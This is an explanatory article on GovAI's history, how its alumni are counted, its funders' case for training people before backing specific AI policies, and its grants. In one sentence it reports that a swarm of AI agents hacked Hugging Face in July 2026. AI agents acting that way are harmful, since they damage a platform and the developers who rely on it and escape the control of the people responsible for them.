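# The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the careers of its alumni: early philanthropy as a bet on people

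## What GovAI is and how it grew out of Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit research and training organisation with offices in London and Washington. Its researchers study how governments and companies should handle artificial intelligence, and its training programmes prepare people to do similar work elsewhere. It began as a handful of academics at Yale and Oxford between 2016 and 2018, when the most impressive AI systems "were more or less toys", as its director Ben Garfinkel put it in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Philanthropists funded the group in those years partly because they hoped its members would one day advise the people who make decisions about AI. Some of them now do so, in government institutes, AI companies and think tanks. How much credit GovAI deserves for that depends on what it was at each stage and who belonged to it.

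### AI governance and field-building

AI governance is the study and practice of the laws, institutions, norms and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. It differs from technical safety research, which is about making AI systems behave as intended. Someone working on governance might ask whether a regulator should give AI companies broad principles or detailed rules, or whether states could monitor AI development by tracking the specialised chips it needs.

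Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who founded GovAI, gave an early definition of the AI governance problem in a set of slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*. He described it as the problem of "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" under which advanced AI would be developed and used to good effect. He also warned against assuming, as some people still do, that those who study a technology's risks must think the technology is harmful on balance, or even that the risks are likely. They need only think that attention could reduce the risks.

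Today GovAI groups most of its research under four questions: how companies can develop and release general-purpose AI responsibly, how governments can regulate those companies, what international coordination can do, and how decisions about access to computing power affect the outcome. It focuses mainly on security threats but also supports work on unemployment, inequality and privacy.

Field-building is spending meant to create a body of trained people, research questions and institutions rather than a particular result or policy. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024), a researcher who spent most of his career at the Oxford institute that first housed GovAI, divides it into steps: persuading other practitioners that a topic deserves study, showing that progress on it is possible, writing research agendas, setting up organisations and, if all goes well, helping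 to steer money and interest towards the field. A funder who pays for this does not know which policies the trained people will recommend.

GovAI's early history follows Sandberg's steps fairly closely. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) set out the research agenda. Dafoe first drafted it in July 2017 and published it in August 2018. It listed questions that a newcomer might take up and cited the little literature that existed. By the time it was published, Dafoe also had an organisation, which he named on the title page.

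### From Yale to Oxford

GovAI had two predecessors. Dafoe started the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale University in 2016, and the Governance of AI Program followed at Oxford in 2017. For a time he was affiliated with both universities. In 2018 his Oxford group became the Centre for the Governance of AI, within the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The new name seems to have marked a rise in status more than a fresh start. GovAI explained in its report for 2018 that it now called itself a "Center" partly to signal its growth and its plans to grow further.

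This is why GovAI gives different dates for its own founding. In its account of its history, it says Dafoe founded it in 2018 and treats the Yale and Oxford groups as forerunners. When it announced its Washington office, GovAI (2026) said it was founded at Yale in 2016, and its report for 2025 also puts the founding ten years earlier. The earlier date refers to the first research group, and the later one to the Centre under its present name. Both are defensible, but tracing careers only from 2018 leaves out people who passed through Yale and moved on.

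Garfinkel is the clearest link between the two periods. He studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale, was a founding member of the group at Yale, and later took a doctorate in international relations at Oxford while working with Dafoe. He researched the security implications of AI and how far anyone can forecast a technology's risks. He also became known for criticizing the classic arguments that AI might cause a catastrophe, which he thought often relied on vague abstractions and toy examples.

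Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung also did much of the work of building GovAI. They joined in 2018 as project managers, filling one and a half posts between them, and Dafoe wrote that he hoped this would make growth possible. Leung was also a researcher, and in 2019 she finished a doctoral thesis on how control over aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography had shifted as each matured, and on what that might mean for AI. GovAI's *Team* page now credits her with having "helped to co-found and lead GovAI", while the organisation's history names only Dafoe as founder. Both descriptions can be right if founding includes turning a professor's research group into an institution, which is roughly what the 2018 hires were for. Anderljung soon became Head of Operations and Policy Engagement, and he used that title in *Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) Annual Report*, which presented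 the 2018 report to readers outside the university. He later ran GovAI's policy work and then its research.

The Oxford team stayed small. According to GovAI, it had five full-time researchers in 2018 and a core team of seven in 2019, when it also launched its first fellowship for newcomers. By 2020 the core team had reached nine. They worked on Chinese AI policy, American public opinion, export controls, technical standards, and a proposal that AI companies promise in advance to share any enormous profits.

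GovAI's work was also hard to separate from that of its host, FHI. The 2018 report lists a paper by Nick Bostrom, FHI's founder and director, among the Centre's outputs, and includes his media appearances alongside those of Dafoe's researchers. The early annual reports therefore include some work that FHI would have produced without GovAI.

### The Future of Humanity Institute and the break with Oxford

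The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a multidisciplinary research group that Bostrom, a philosopher, set up at Oxford in 2005 to study the largest questions about humanity's future, including the risk that people might destroy themselves with their own technology. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, although most of its later researchers were not philosophers. According to FHI's closing statement, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The university's short statement, reproduced in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* on the forum LessWrong, thanked the researchers and gave no reason for the closure. Bostrom spoke of "death by bureaucracy", as quoted in the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*.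 The fullest independent account, Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, reports complaints from both sides. FHI staff reckoned that getting one small grant paid into their account had taken 308 emails. The university objected to staff who travelled without risk assessments and let small bills run on, and a former FHI member, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that being uncooperative had badly hurt the institute. Ough found an underlying difference in values, with the faculty prizing well-cited papers in prestigious journals and FHI prizing ideas that might improve the world. The faculty's chair declined to be interviewed, so Ough's account rests mostly on FHI's own people, which gives some extra weight to those among them who blamed FHI.

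GovAI had left Oxford three years before the closure, for a different stated reason. In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The university said that he could not hold both jobs, and that GovAI could remain an Oxford research centre only if he kept his Oxford one. GovAI announced that it had therefore chosen to become an independent non-profit. It had already been considering this because a non-profit would have less administrative overhead and most of the people it regarded as members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. GovAI did not mention FHI's hiring freeze, which had begun the year before, in the announcement. But looking back on 2021, it named greater freedom in hiring and fundraising as a particularly significant result of leaving, so the freeze probably played a part.

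According to Sandberg, FHI tended to develop a new subject in its "greenhouse" and let it go once it could stand alone. GovAI's exit fits that description, though an employment rule determined when it left.

Leaving Oxford also changed who led GovAI. GovAI first said Dafoe would stay on as co-leader, and a reader asked how an organisation partly led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies. When GovAI relaunched, Garfinkel led it as Acting Director and Dafoe advised it as President. Anderljung, by now Head of Policy, managed the departure with Alexis Carlier, who handled strategy, and Anne le Roux, who ran operations.

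### Independence, London and Washington

After becoming independent of the university, GovAI at first stayed in Oxford, in the same building as FHI. It relied on a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that takes in donations and handles administration for a project that isn't a legal entity. The sponsor was initially the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It was later Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity to which the centre belonged. This arrangement placed GovAI in the same social and financial network as several of its funders.

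GovAI's arrangement with Effective Ventures ended in 2024. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes the new structure, in which an American charity controls a British subsidiary and GovAI's own staff do the operational work that Effective Ventures used to do. The advisory board became a formal board of directors, and Dafoe stepped down from it during the change, though he remains an affiliate. The new directors included Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI member who had criticised that institute's dealings with the university.

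In April 2025 GovAI's British office moved from Oxford to King's Cross in central London. GovAI wanted to recruit from a larger pool and be closer to policymakers and other policy organisations. It planned to use the space for visitors and events as well as for its own researchers. By the end of that year it had 40 full-time staff, including people in temporary visiting posts.

GovAI had sent comments to American federal agencies as early as 2022, but it had no permanent staff in Washington. On 13 November 2026 it announced a permanent office there, which it had set up over the previous year, along with training programmes for people who work on American AI policy. Garfinkel is now Executive Director. John Halstead has taken over managing research from Anderljung, who is now Principal Researcher.

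GovAI's work has become more practical. In 2021 it described most of its research to date as "fairly foundational", with a recent turn towards concrete advice. By 2024 its staff were giving AI companies feedback on their safety rules and helping to draft the code of practice under the European Union's AI law.

### Who counts as a GovAI person

People can be connected to GovAI in at least four ways. Some are former staff, and others have completed one of its courses or placements, such as the three-month Seasonal Fellowship or a one-year post as a Research Scholar. Affiliates keep a loose tie to GovAI while working for another employer, and co-authors have written a paper with someone there. "Alumni" is best kept for people who have left the staff or finished a programme. GovAI uses the word less consistently. In its 2025 report, the share of alumni working in the field a year later is based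 only on graduates of the fellowship.

The totals depend heavily on who is counted. For 2020, GovAI reported nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators, so an outsider could put the group's size at nine or thirty. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report published that year on how AI developers could make their claims about safety checkable, was led by researchers at the AI company OpenAI. Its 59 contributing authors included three GovAI researchers and six affiliates. Counting every co-author would add dozens of people who had no other tie to GovAI.

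GovAI's influence is hardest to judge for affiliates, because they tend to have impressive jobs that GovAI did not help them get. William Isaac, who now leads ethics research at Google DeepMind, is on the current list of affiliates, but he was already a research scientist at DeepMind when he spoke at a GovAI event in Oxford in 2019. Publications are hard to credit for the same reason. GovAI's 2019 report lists OpenAI's blog post introducing the language model GPT-2 among its affiliates' publications, because Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the post, worked at OpenAI and was also affiliated with GovAI.

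The groups also overlap, so they can't simply be added together. Leung is a former member of staff and a current affiliate. Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, was a Research Scholar before she became an affiliate. Michael Bennett, a political philosopher, was a fellow in early 2026 and then joined the staff to help run the fellowship, according to his GovAI page, so he is both a graduate of the fellowship and an employee. Research Scholars count towards the 40 staff while they hold their posts and become alumni when they leave.

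Even a strict count of alumni includes people who had very different amounts of contact with GovAI. Anderljung's early colleagues spent years in a team of fewer than ten, where Dafoe could shape what they worked on. Someone who finishes GovAI's remote policy course has studied part-time for twelve weeks. If one person from each group later takes a job in a ministry, both count as alumni in government, but it is much easier to argue that the early colleague got there because of GovAI.

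## Why funders paid for researchers before they knew which policies to support

GovAI's largest known funder was Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, which mainly gave away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had made grants related to AI governance since 2015 but said little about its reasons until late 2020. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, by Luke Muehlhauser, who led that work, gives the aim as improving the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the course of the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Muehlhauser admitted that he had no concrete list of policy goals, because his expectations about their long-run effects kept changing. Open Philanthropy still gave money, including for research and for bringing new people into the field.

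### Uncertainty about the direction of an effect

Muehlhauser could argue for or against the main policies. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might make a catastrophe less likely, or it might let countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperating take the lead. Faster AI development might bring economic growth that eases political conflict, or it might leave too little time to make the technology safe. He called this "sign uncertainty," meaning uncertainty about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. He said he had encountered it more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other fields, including technical safety research.

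Open Philanthropy used two imaginary grants of $1 million to show how a risk of harm lowers a grant's value. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. The second has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so its expected value is only 20 units, at $50,000 each. The second grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but it is worth half as much as the first, which may put it below the minimum return a funder will accept. A funder that practises "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes, can absorb grants that achieve nothing, but grants that backfire are much more damaging.

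None of this shows that a funder should pay for people, since it could equally well save its money or leave the field. Open Philanthropy funded research into how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing, as well as field-building through scholarships, careers advice and organisations such as GovAI. It also paid for training and advice for governments, and backed a few goals it already thought were good, such as better methods for confirming that an advanced AI system will behave as intended. Its funding was therefore only partly a bet on people. But it listed GovAI both as a source of research and as a place that develops researchers, and when it later renewed its support, one stated purpose was "a talent pipeline" for newcomers.

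### Research as a way of producing experts

GovAI's founder, Dafoe, made the fullest case for funding people in a September 2020 essay. He argued that research is valuable if it helps someone, perhaps a chief executive, a general or a head of state, make an important decision well. Under what he called the product model, research does this by providing a written answer to a specific question. Vaccine research fits this model, because everyone knows in advance what the product is for. Under the field-building model, research is valuable mostly because the people doing it become more competent, gain standing and contacts, and screen, train and place junior colleagues. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the written product.

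The 80% figure is one man's estimate, and he ran an organisation whose output would have been hard to value in any other way. He did point out that researchers usually have the opposite incentive, since promising a concrete result makes a grant application stronger than promising a general gain in expertise. He also thought a field-building group should still try to write good papers. Governments do something similar when they award research fellowships on the merits of the proposals but justify the spending by the skilled people it produces.

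Dafoe's main example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. The novelist H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch of their dangers helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that the world would need some form of global control. But when governments tried to arrange it in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details nobody could have foreseen in 1913, from bargaining over Eastern Europe to the personalities of Truman and Stalin. Dafoe inferred that anyone who writes a detailed plan for the international control of AI many years ahead is almost certain to fail. He thought the useful way to prepare was to build up experts on many subjects who can adapt their knowledge and are trusted by people in power.

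The example also shows the limits of having experts available. Robert Oppenheimer and others contributed to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the most serious plan of the period. According to Dafoe, a general nearly stopped it, and Bernard Baruch, who had to argue for it, distorted it and did so badly. No agreement on international control followed.

Uncertainty about how AI would develop gave Dafoe another reason to spread the money. If a single, vastly superhuman system is likely to emerge quickly, researchers should focus on the few laboratories that might build it. If AI instead spreads through the economy and the armed forces as electricity did, experts on competition law, inequality and nuclear deterrence become more important. Dafoe took both possibilities seriously, and in its report for 2020 GovAI concluded that it should acquire "a diverse portfolio of expertise" and accept that its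 own work covered only a small part of the problem.

Dafoe thanked Muehlhauser for his input on the essay, and Muehlhauser cited the essay in his post, saying that their priorities overlapped but were not identical. Because the founder and the funder did not reach these views independently, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

Put together, their argument has four premises:

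1. Nobody can yet tell reliably whether the main policies would do good or harm, but people will be able to judge better later.
2. It takes so long to train people and for them to earn trust that a funder has to start before the need is obvious.
3. The demand for their advice will come suddenly.
4. Their expertise will be useful whichever policy proves right.

### A worked example

To see how much depends on each premise, suppose a policy produces a gain of 10 if it pushes in the right direction and a loss of 10 if it pushes in the wrong one. If *p* is the chance of choosing the right direction and *r* is the chance that somebody is in a position to act on the choice, the expected value is *r* × 10 × (2*p* − 1).

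| Choice | Chance of the right sign | Chance of being able to act | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back the policy now | 60% | 100% | 2 |
| Wait for better judgement, with action guaranteed | 85% | 100% | 7 |
| Train people who will judge later | 85% | 40% | 2.8 |
| Train people who cannot change their minds | 60% | 40% | 0.8 |

Waiting helps only if someone is later in a position to act, and in this example only 40% of the people trained reach a post where they can. Training them is still better than backing the policy now, which has a 60% chance of being right. The break-even point is 2/7, or about 29%. If a smaller share reached a useful post, the funder would do better to back the policy now.

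Trainees' judgement also has to improve a good deal. With 40% of them in useful posts, they must be right at least 75% of the time for training to match the immediate policy. If they keep the beliefs they had when recruited, their reliability stays at 60% and the value of training falls to 0.8. Their ability to change their minds is worth more here than any likely improvement in job placement.

The example favors the immediate policy by assuming that a funded policy is certain to become law. If its chance of adoption were one half, its value would fall to 1, and training would break even at about 14%. The example also assumes that the options cost the same and that a funder can choose only one. Real funders can divide their money, as Open Philanthropy did.

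### Whether anyone became better at judging policies

In April 2023 Muehlhauser published *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), the list he had been unable to write in 2020. He proposed, among other things, that developers of the most advanced models should need a licence, that the government should track cutting-edge chips, and that companies should have to report certain accidents. He warned that any of the twelve might do more harm than good. A year earlier he had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories and AI research, but he now weakly opposed them because they might bring powerful AI sooner. He added that more analysis could change his mind again.

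His reversal is good evidence that it was uncertain whether such policies would help or do harm. A funder who had campaigned for those subsidies because of his earlier opinion would have regretted it within a year. The reversal is much weaker evidence that judgement had improved, since an opinion can change without becoming more accurate.

In late 2022 Open Philanthropy commissioned a survey from the think tank Rethink Priorities, which published it as *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. The researchers wrote to 229 people whom they thought knowledgeable about long-term AI governance and received 107 responses. They asked, among other things, how people would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. The researchers gave the field's lack of "strategic clarity" as their reason for asking, so two years after Muehlhauser's post Open Philanthropy was still paying to find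 out which goals it should support. *Components of strategic clarity*, a review of the same field, likewise describes "pervasive uncertainty" about which goals or policies to pursue, and adds that many researchers did not know what their colleagues were working on or what assumptions lay behind that work.

GovAI found far more agreement when it asked a narrower question. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, its researchers sent 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do to 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. According to GovAI's *New Survey*, on average 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice and 4.6% disagreed. The most disputed practice was avoiding sudden jumps in capability, where 16.2% disagreed. Respondents overwhelmingly supported assessing risks before release and testing models for dangerous capabilities.

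This suggests that sign uncertainty was always more severe for some policies than for others. A company is unlikely to do much damage by checking whether its model could help someone build a weapon, and a funder in 2018 could probably have backed that idea without waiting for a generation of experts. But the respondents were judging the conduct of companies, not laws that might shift AI development to another country. GovAI also chose whom to ask, and 41 of the 92 did not answer.

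Foreign-policy experts sound much less settled. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked them who would possess the most advanced AI by 2035 and how the world would govern it. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future* that the experts disagreed on almost everything, but agreed that nobody was prepared for what might be coming. These were forecasts, and people can disagree about the future while agreeing on a policy. Still, the survey offers little evidence that judgement on contested policies has risen to anything like the invented 85%.

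### Training time and sudden demand

In his 2018 research agenda, Dafoe wrote that people in mature fields need years of reading and trial and error before they can contribute, but that getting up to speed in a field as new as AI governance can take "several months". If months are enough, a funder could wait until demand is clear and train people then. The case for starting years ahead therefore has to rest less on the time it takes to learn the subject than on the time it takes to gain seniority and trust.

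In his agenda, Dafoe asks readers to imagine that in a year's time a leading AI laboratory concludes that, with a big push, it could reach superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber operations or persuasion within six to 24 months. The laboratory does not know which abilities will come first or how to build the system safely, and it wants advice. There would be time to consult existing experts but hardly any to train new ones. An abstract on GovAI's website similarly describes much AI governance work as preparation for "a constitutional moment" in which people can create lasting institutions.

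Muehlhauser's historical model for such a moment was the Nunn–Lugar Act. As the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it on controlling Soviet nuclear weapons, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then stayed to draft the legislation with the senators' staff. Nunn later recalled that they had built a consensus within three or four weeks. Open Philanthropy noted that by 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads.

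Muehlhauser offered this example only as proof that technology governance can have very large effects. It is a mixed precedent for funding people before policies. Carter's expertise was ready when the senators needed it, but the foundations knew they wanted to keep the weapons out of the wrong hands, and they paid for a specific report after the crisis had begun. That is rather close to the product model. The example is also a single success that the funder chose from an unknown number of attempts.

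In AI, the sudden demand did arrive, and this premise has held up best of the four. Muehlhauser wrote his twelve ideas in 2023 because many people were asking him for them after recent advances. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* lists what happened next in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley published principles for regulating AI in June 2023, the Biden administration issued a wide-ranging executive order in October, and a bipartisan group of senators held nine forums on AI late in the year. In April 2024, Mitt Romney and several colleagues released a framework for dealing with extreme risks.

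When the occasion came, however, nobody to Muehlhauser's knowledge had worked out any of the twelve ideas in enough detail for a government to implement it immediately, although experts had begun to draft the details. Someone who believes in the product model could fairly say that, after eight years of grants, something should have been ready to enact. A defender of field-building would reply that the people drafting the details were the return on the money. Both have a point, but the episode suggests that finished proposals were needed as well as experts. Coefficient Giving now seems to want both. Caleb Watney, whom it appointed to run its public policy work, says in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) that philanthropy should put "well-vetted ideas on the shelf and thoughtful people in the room".

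A more recent emergency supports the funders' case better. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Smith (2026) recounts in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that OpenAI turned to Redwood Research, a technical safety group that the funder had helped start. Redwood's chief scientist helped carry out an independent investigation. Nobody could have created that group in the week of the hack. However, Redwood does technical work, and the funder was already less uncertain about whether such work would help or harm.

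### Opportunities that close while people train

Waiting is valuable only if the decision is still open afterwards. In the worked example, training experts beats supporting the policy immediately only if there is at least a 71% chance that the opportunity will still exist when the experts are ready. Other people keep making rules in the meantime, and a funder who waits may leave those decisions to people with fewer doubts.

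*Radical Optionality*, by the legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026), applies much the same reasoning to governments as Muehlhauser and Dafoe applied to philanthropy. It argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build up their ability to regulate well later. It points out that rules are hard to change once a government has committed to them, and gives the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model from a base whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Had the bill become law, legislators would have needed to pass a new one to change the threshold.

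Rules that are hard to change are a reason not to legislate too early, but they also make it harder to influence policy after someone else has set its direction. Winter and Bullock accept that waiting is risky, because recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers all take years. They say a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late for a measured response.

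They also offer an option besides contested policies and people, which is to support policies that promise smaller gains but are less likely to backfire. A government can require AI companies to report on their safety measures and can protect employees who disclose dangers, without committing itself to much else. To extend the invented example, a policy with a 90% chance of helping and a gain or loss of 3 has an expected value of 2.4, which beats the contested policy and comes close to training. Uncertainty about whether licences or export controls would do good or harm was therefore a poor reason to hold back on every policy.

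The funders have moved some way towards this view. Speaking to Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, Tuna regretted being slow to act on children's exposure to lead, and said that "uncertainty doesn't have to mean inaction". She was talking about public health, where there is little doubt that the policy does good, so her remark applies only partly to AI. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving says it has cut the time it takes to decide on grants because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. It still gives a version of the argument about long training times, which is that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. It says that most of its AI teams hedge across different timelines, while one plans specifically for short ones.

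### People with views of their own

In the worked example, the trained experts support the right policy once the evidence comes in. But Dafoe and Muehlhauser both proposed to be selective about whom they recruited. Dafoe wanted to enlarge the group of people "who care about long-term AI governance issues" and to give prestige to those with thoughtful views on long-term risk. Open Philanthropy looked for capable people with a passion for making transformative AI turn out well. Caring about a risk does not commit anyone to a particular policy, but someone who believes that AI might cause a catastrophe is surely more likely to favour licensing it than someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

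The economist Tyler Cowen, who was outside that circle, said he could accept some of the ideas on Muehlhauser's list if governments applied them liberally. A reader posted his comments beneath the forum copy of the list. Cowen thought the proposal for security features on chips looked like a plan for "a complete surveillance society" and would drive activity underground. He also asked why Muehlhauser proposed so many regulations without proposing to end the government subsidies that speed AI up. Muehlhauser had come to doubt some of those subsidies, but he said so in a note instead of including it among his twelve ideas. Cowen may be wrong about the chips, but advisers who all worry about the same risk could all be wrong about them too, and probably none of them would notice.

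The funders' answer is to support a variety of people. Dafoe wanted the field to be a "Metropolis" with dense links to computer science, social science and policymaking, not an isolated island. Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy would support useful work even if the people doing it had no interest in transformative AI, and its grants to established Washington think tanks fit that description. Watney also speaks of pluralism. People with different starting points are less likely to make the same mistake, and they may correct one another and so raise the reliability on which the calculation depends. Even if the funder's grantees as a whole were varied enough to do this, GovAI's own recruits may not have been.

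### Training people can also backfire

Sign uncertainty applies to training experts as well as to policies, because a training programme may also change the world for the worse. Its graduates might join AI companies and help them to move faster or to resist sensible rules. They might also persuade governments that AI is decisive for national power. Dafoe warned in his agenda that the mere perception of such military or economic potential could set off a heavily funded race, in which developers would cut corners on safety. A field devoted to the strategic importance of AI is bound to spread that perception to some extent.

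In 2023, Muehlhauser applied this kind of doubt to technical training. He guessed that a national research cloud (shared computing power for American researchers) would be unhelpful, partly because it would increase the number of people able to train dangerously large models. Training lawyers and political scientists doesn't add to that number, but having more of them could still make things worse in other ways. In the worked example, training is worth 2.8 and the immediate policy 2, so side effects that reduced the value of training by an average of only 0.8 would cancel its advantage.

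Open Philanthropy did not claim that its grants avoided this problem. Muehlhauser said that some uncertainty typically remained about whether even the work he most admired would do good or harm. A more defensible argument for funding researchers is that a person can admit a mistake next year, while a law usually stays in force until someone assembles the votes to repeal it. That seems generally right to me, but it is an advantage only if the person is willing to admit the mistake and has not already helped to pass the law.

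### What would count for and against the bet

The surge of interest in 2023 allows some of this to be checked. The bet looks good if people from GovAI held useful posts when governments and companies sought advice, or could move into them within months, and if equally capable people would not otherwise have filled those posts. It looks better if they revised their recommendations as AI changed, disagreed with their funders when the evidence warranted it, and had a lasting effect on decisions. It looks bad if they arrived after the important choices had been made, if they recommended in 2024 what they already believed in 2018, or if governments later had to undo what they had advised.

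Alumni's job titles are weak evidence that the bet on them paid off. The share of fellowship graduates who remain in the field is only an upper limit on the share who could be in a position to act, since many people in a field never get near a decision. The funder's early start is also weak evidence. Coefficient Giving now credits Muehlhauser and two colleagues with "prescient" work on these problems before the rest of the world caught up. Foreseeing that AI would matter is a real achievement, but a funder could do that and still train people who gave bad advice.

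The funder says it has learned from its own record. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal, its staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and have watched what effect, if any, those grants had, partly through private information about the recipients. Outsiders cannot check that private information, but they can check who held which post and when, and sometimes who drafted what. It is hardest to establish whether the policies did good, because the doubt that led Muehlhauser to fund researchers still applies to many of the policies they later recommended.

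## The grants to GovAI and to similar academic groups

Open Philanthropy funded Dafoe's research before GovAI had its present name. In July 2017 it recommended two gifts to Yale, totaling $299,320, for his work on the global politics of AI. According to Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* (2017), the costs included two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, and Dafoe would do part of the work at FHI over the following year. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, funded many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. Open Philanthropy later recommended another £323,646 (about $430,000) to Oxford so that Dafoe could continue the work at FHI. Open Philanthropy's list of grants to GovAI starts only in 2020, so this earlier money is easy to overlook.

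### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to GovAI from 2020 to February 2025. The table below adds the earlier gifts for Dafoe's work and the grants from later in 2025.

| Date | Amount | Paid to or through | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $299,320 | Yale University | Dafoe's research |
| After the Yale gifts | $429,770 | University of Oxford | Dafoe's research at FHI |
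| May 2020 | $450,000 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | General support, intended for three visiting researchers |
| December 2021 | $2,537,600 | Centre for Effective Altruism | Field-building, over two years |
| September 2022 | $50,532 | GovAI | Workshop on computing power |
| 2022 or 2023 | $19,200 | GovAI | Research assistant |
| May 2023 | $3,000,000 | GovAI | General support |
| October 2024 | $2,500,000 | GovAI | General support |
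| November 2024 | $400,000 | GovAI | General support, over two years |
| November 2024 | $600,000 | GovAI | General support |
| February 2025 | $441,613 | GovAI | Field-building |
| February 2025 | $2,995,207 | GovAI | General support |
| May 2025 | Not stated | GovAI | Not stated |
| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | GovAI | General support |

The stated amounts add up to about $16.5 million. The true total is higher, because Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) mentions a grant made the month before without giving its amount.

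The May 2023 grant is easy to count twice when checking the sum, because two sources report different values for it. Open Philanthropy reported $1.5 million after a revision in March 2024, and Good Ventures reported $3 million after another revision that July. Open Philanthropy's list includes the grant only once, at $3 million, so adding the two figures would overstate GovAI's funding by $1.5 million. The revisions suggest that the funder agreed to some of this money more than a year after May 2023.

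The opposite problem arises in February 2025, when one line covers two awards. Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant records, reproduces the funder's notes in *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*, which describe the $2,995,207 as two grants combined. Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* (2025) records a third award that month. The date of the 2022 workshop grant also comes from Longterm Wiki (2026).

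Open Philanthropy's grants went through different organisations as GovAI changed. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is a charity that supports university research groups, partly by paying for things their universities would be slow to arrange. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for using an outside charity for the visitors grant, but it was probably convenient because FHI's hiring freeze began that year. By December 2021 GovAI had left Oxford, and the Centre for Effective Altruism received the money as its fiscal sponsor. That grant was more than five times the size of the previous one. Some of the increase may reflect the cost of running an independent organisation.

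Open Philanthropy labelled only about $3 million of the total as field-building, and GovAI planned to spend part of that on research. General support can also pay for fellowships, and GovAI could decide how to divide it. We therefore can't work out from the grants what Open Philanthropy paid to train each person.

### Other donors

The other grants with published amounts are much smaller. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, recommended $276,000 for Dafoe's work while he was at Yale, according to its page *Governance of AI Programme*.

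The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for a few wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the first half of 2021, its *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) listed just $17,000 for GovAI, from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and $253,000 from Tallinn for Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart, who were working on AI governance with GovAI. The next announcement, *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), listed $591,000 from Tallinn for GovAI itself.

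The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives totals up to July 2022 in its entry *Centre for the Governance of AI*. It lists nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which pool donations and pass them on to projects. The first two totals match the individual grants if one leaves out the early gifts for Dafoe and the money for Trager and Barnhart.

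Tallinn may also have paid for part of the support GovAI received from the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the Effective Altruism Funds. He gave the fund $675,000 in the first half of 2021, and the entry cites the fund's July 2021 report as its source for the $170,000.

GovAI thanked Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and makes grants, in its reports for 2024 and 2025 but didn't say how much Longview gave. In 2024 GovAI also named the Waking Up Foundation and Frank Batten IV, and mentioned several anonymous donors. These contributions could be large. GovAI spent about $18 million over 2024 and 2025, while the Open Philanthropy awards dated to those years come to about $9.7 million, plus the unknown amount from May 2025. The comparison is rough because grants can cover more than one year, and Open Philanthropy spread one of its November 2024 awards over two.

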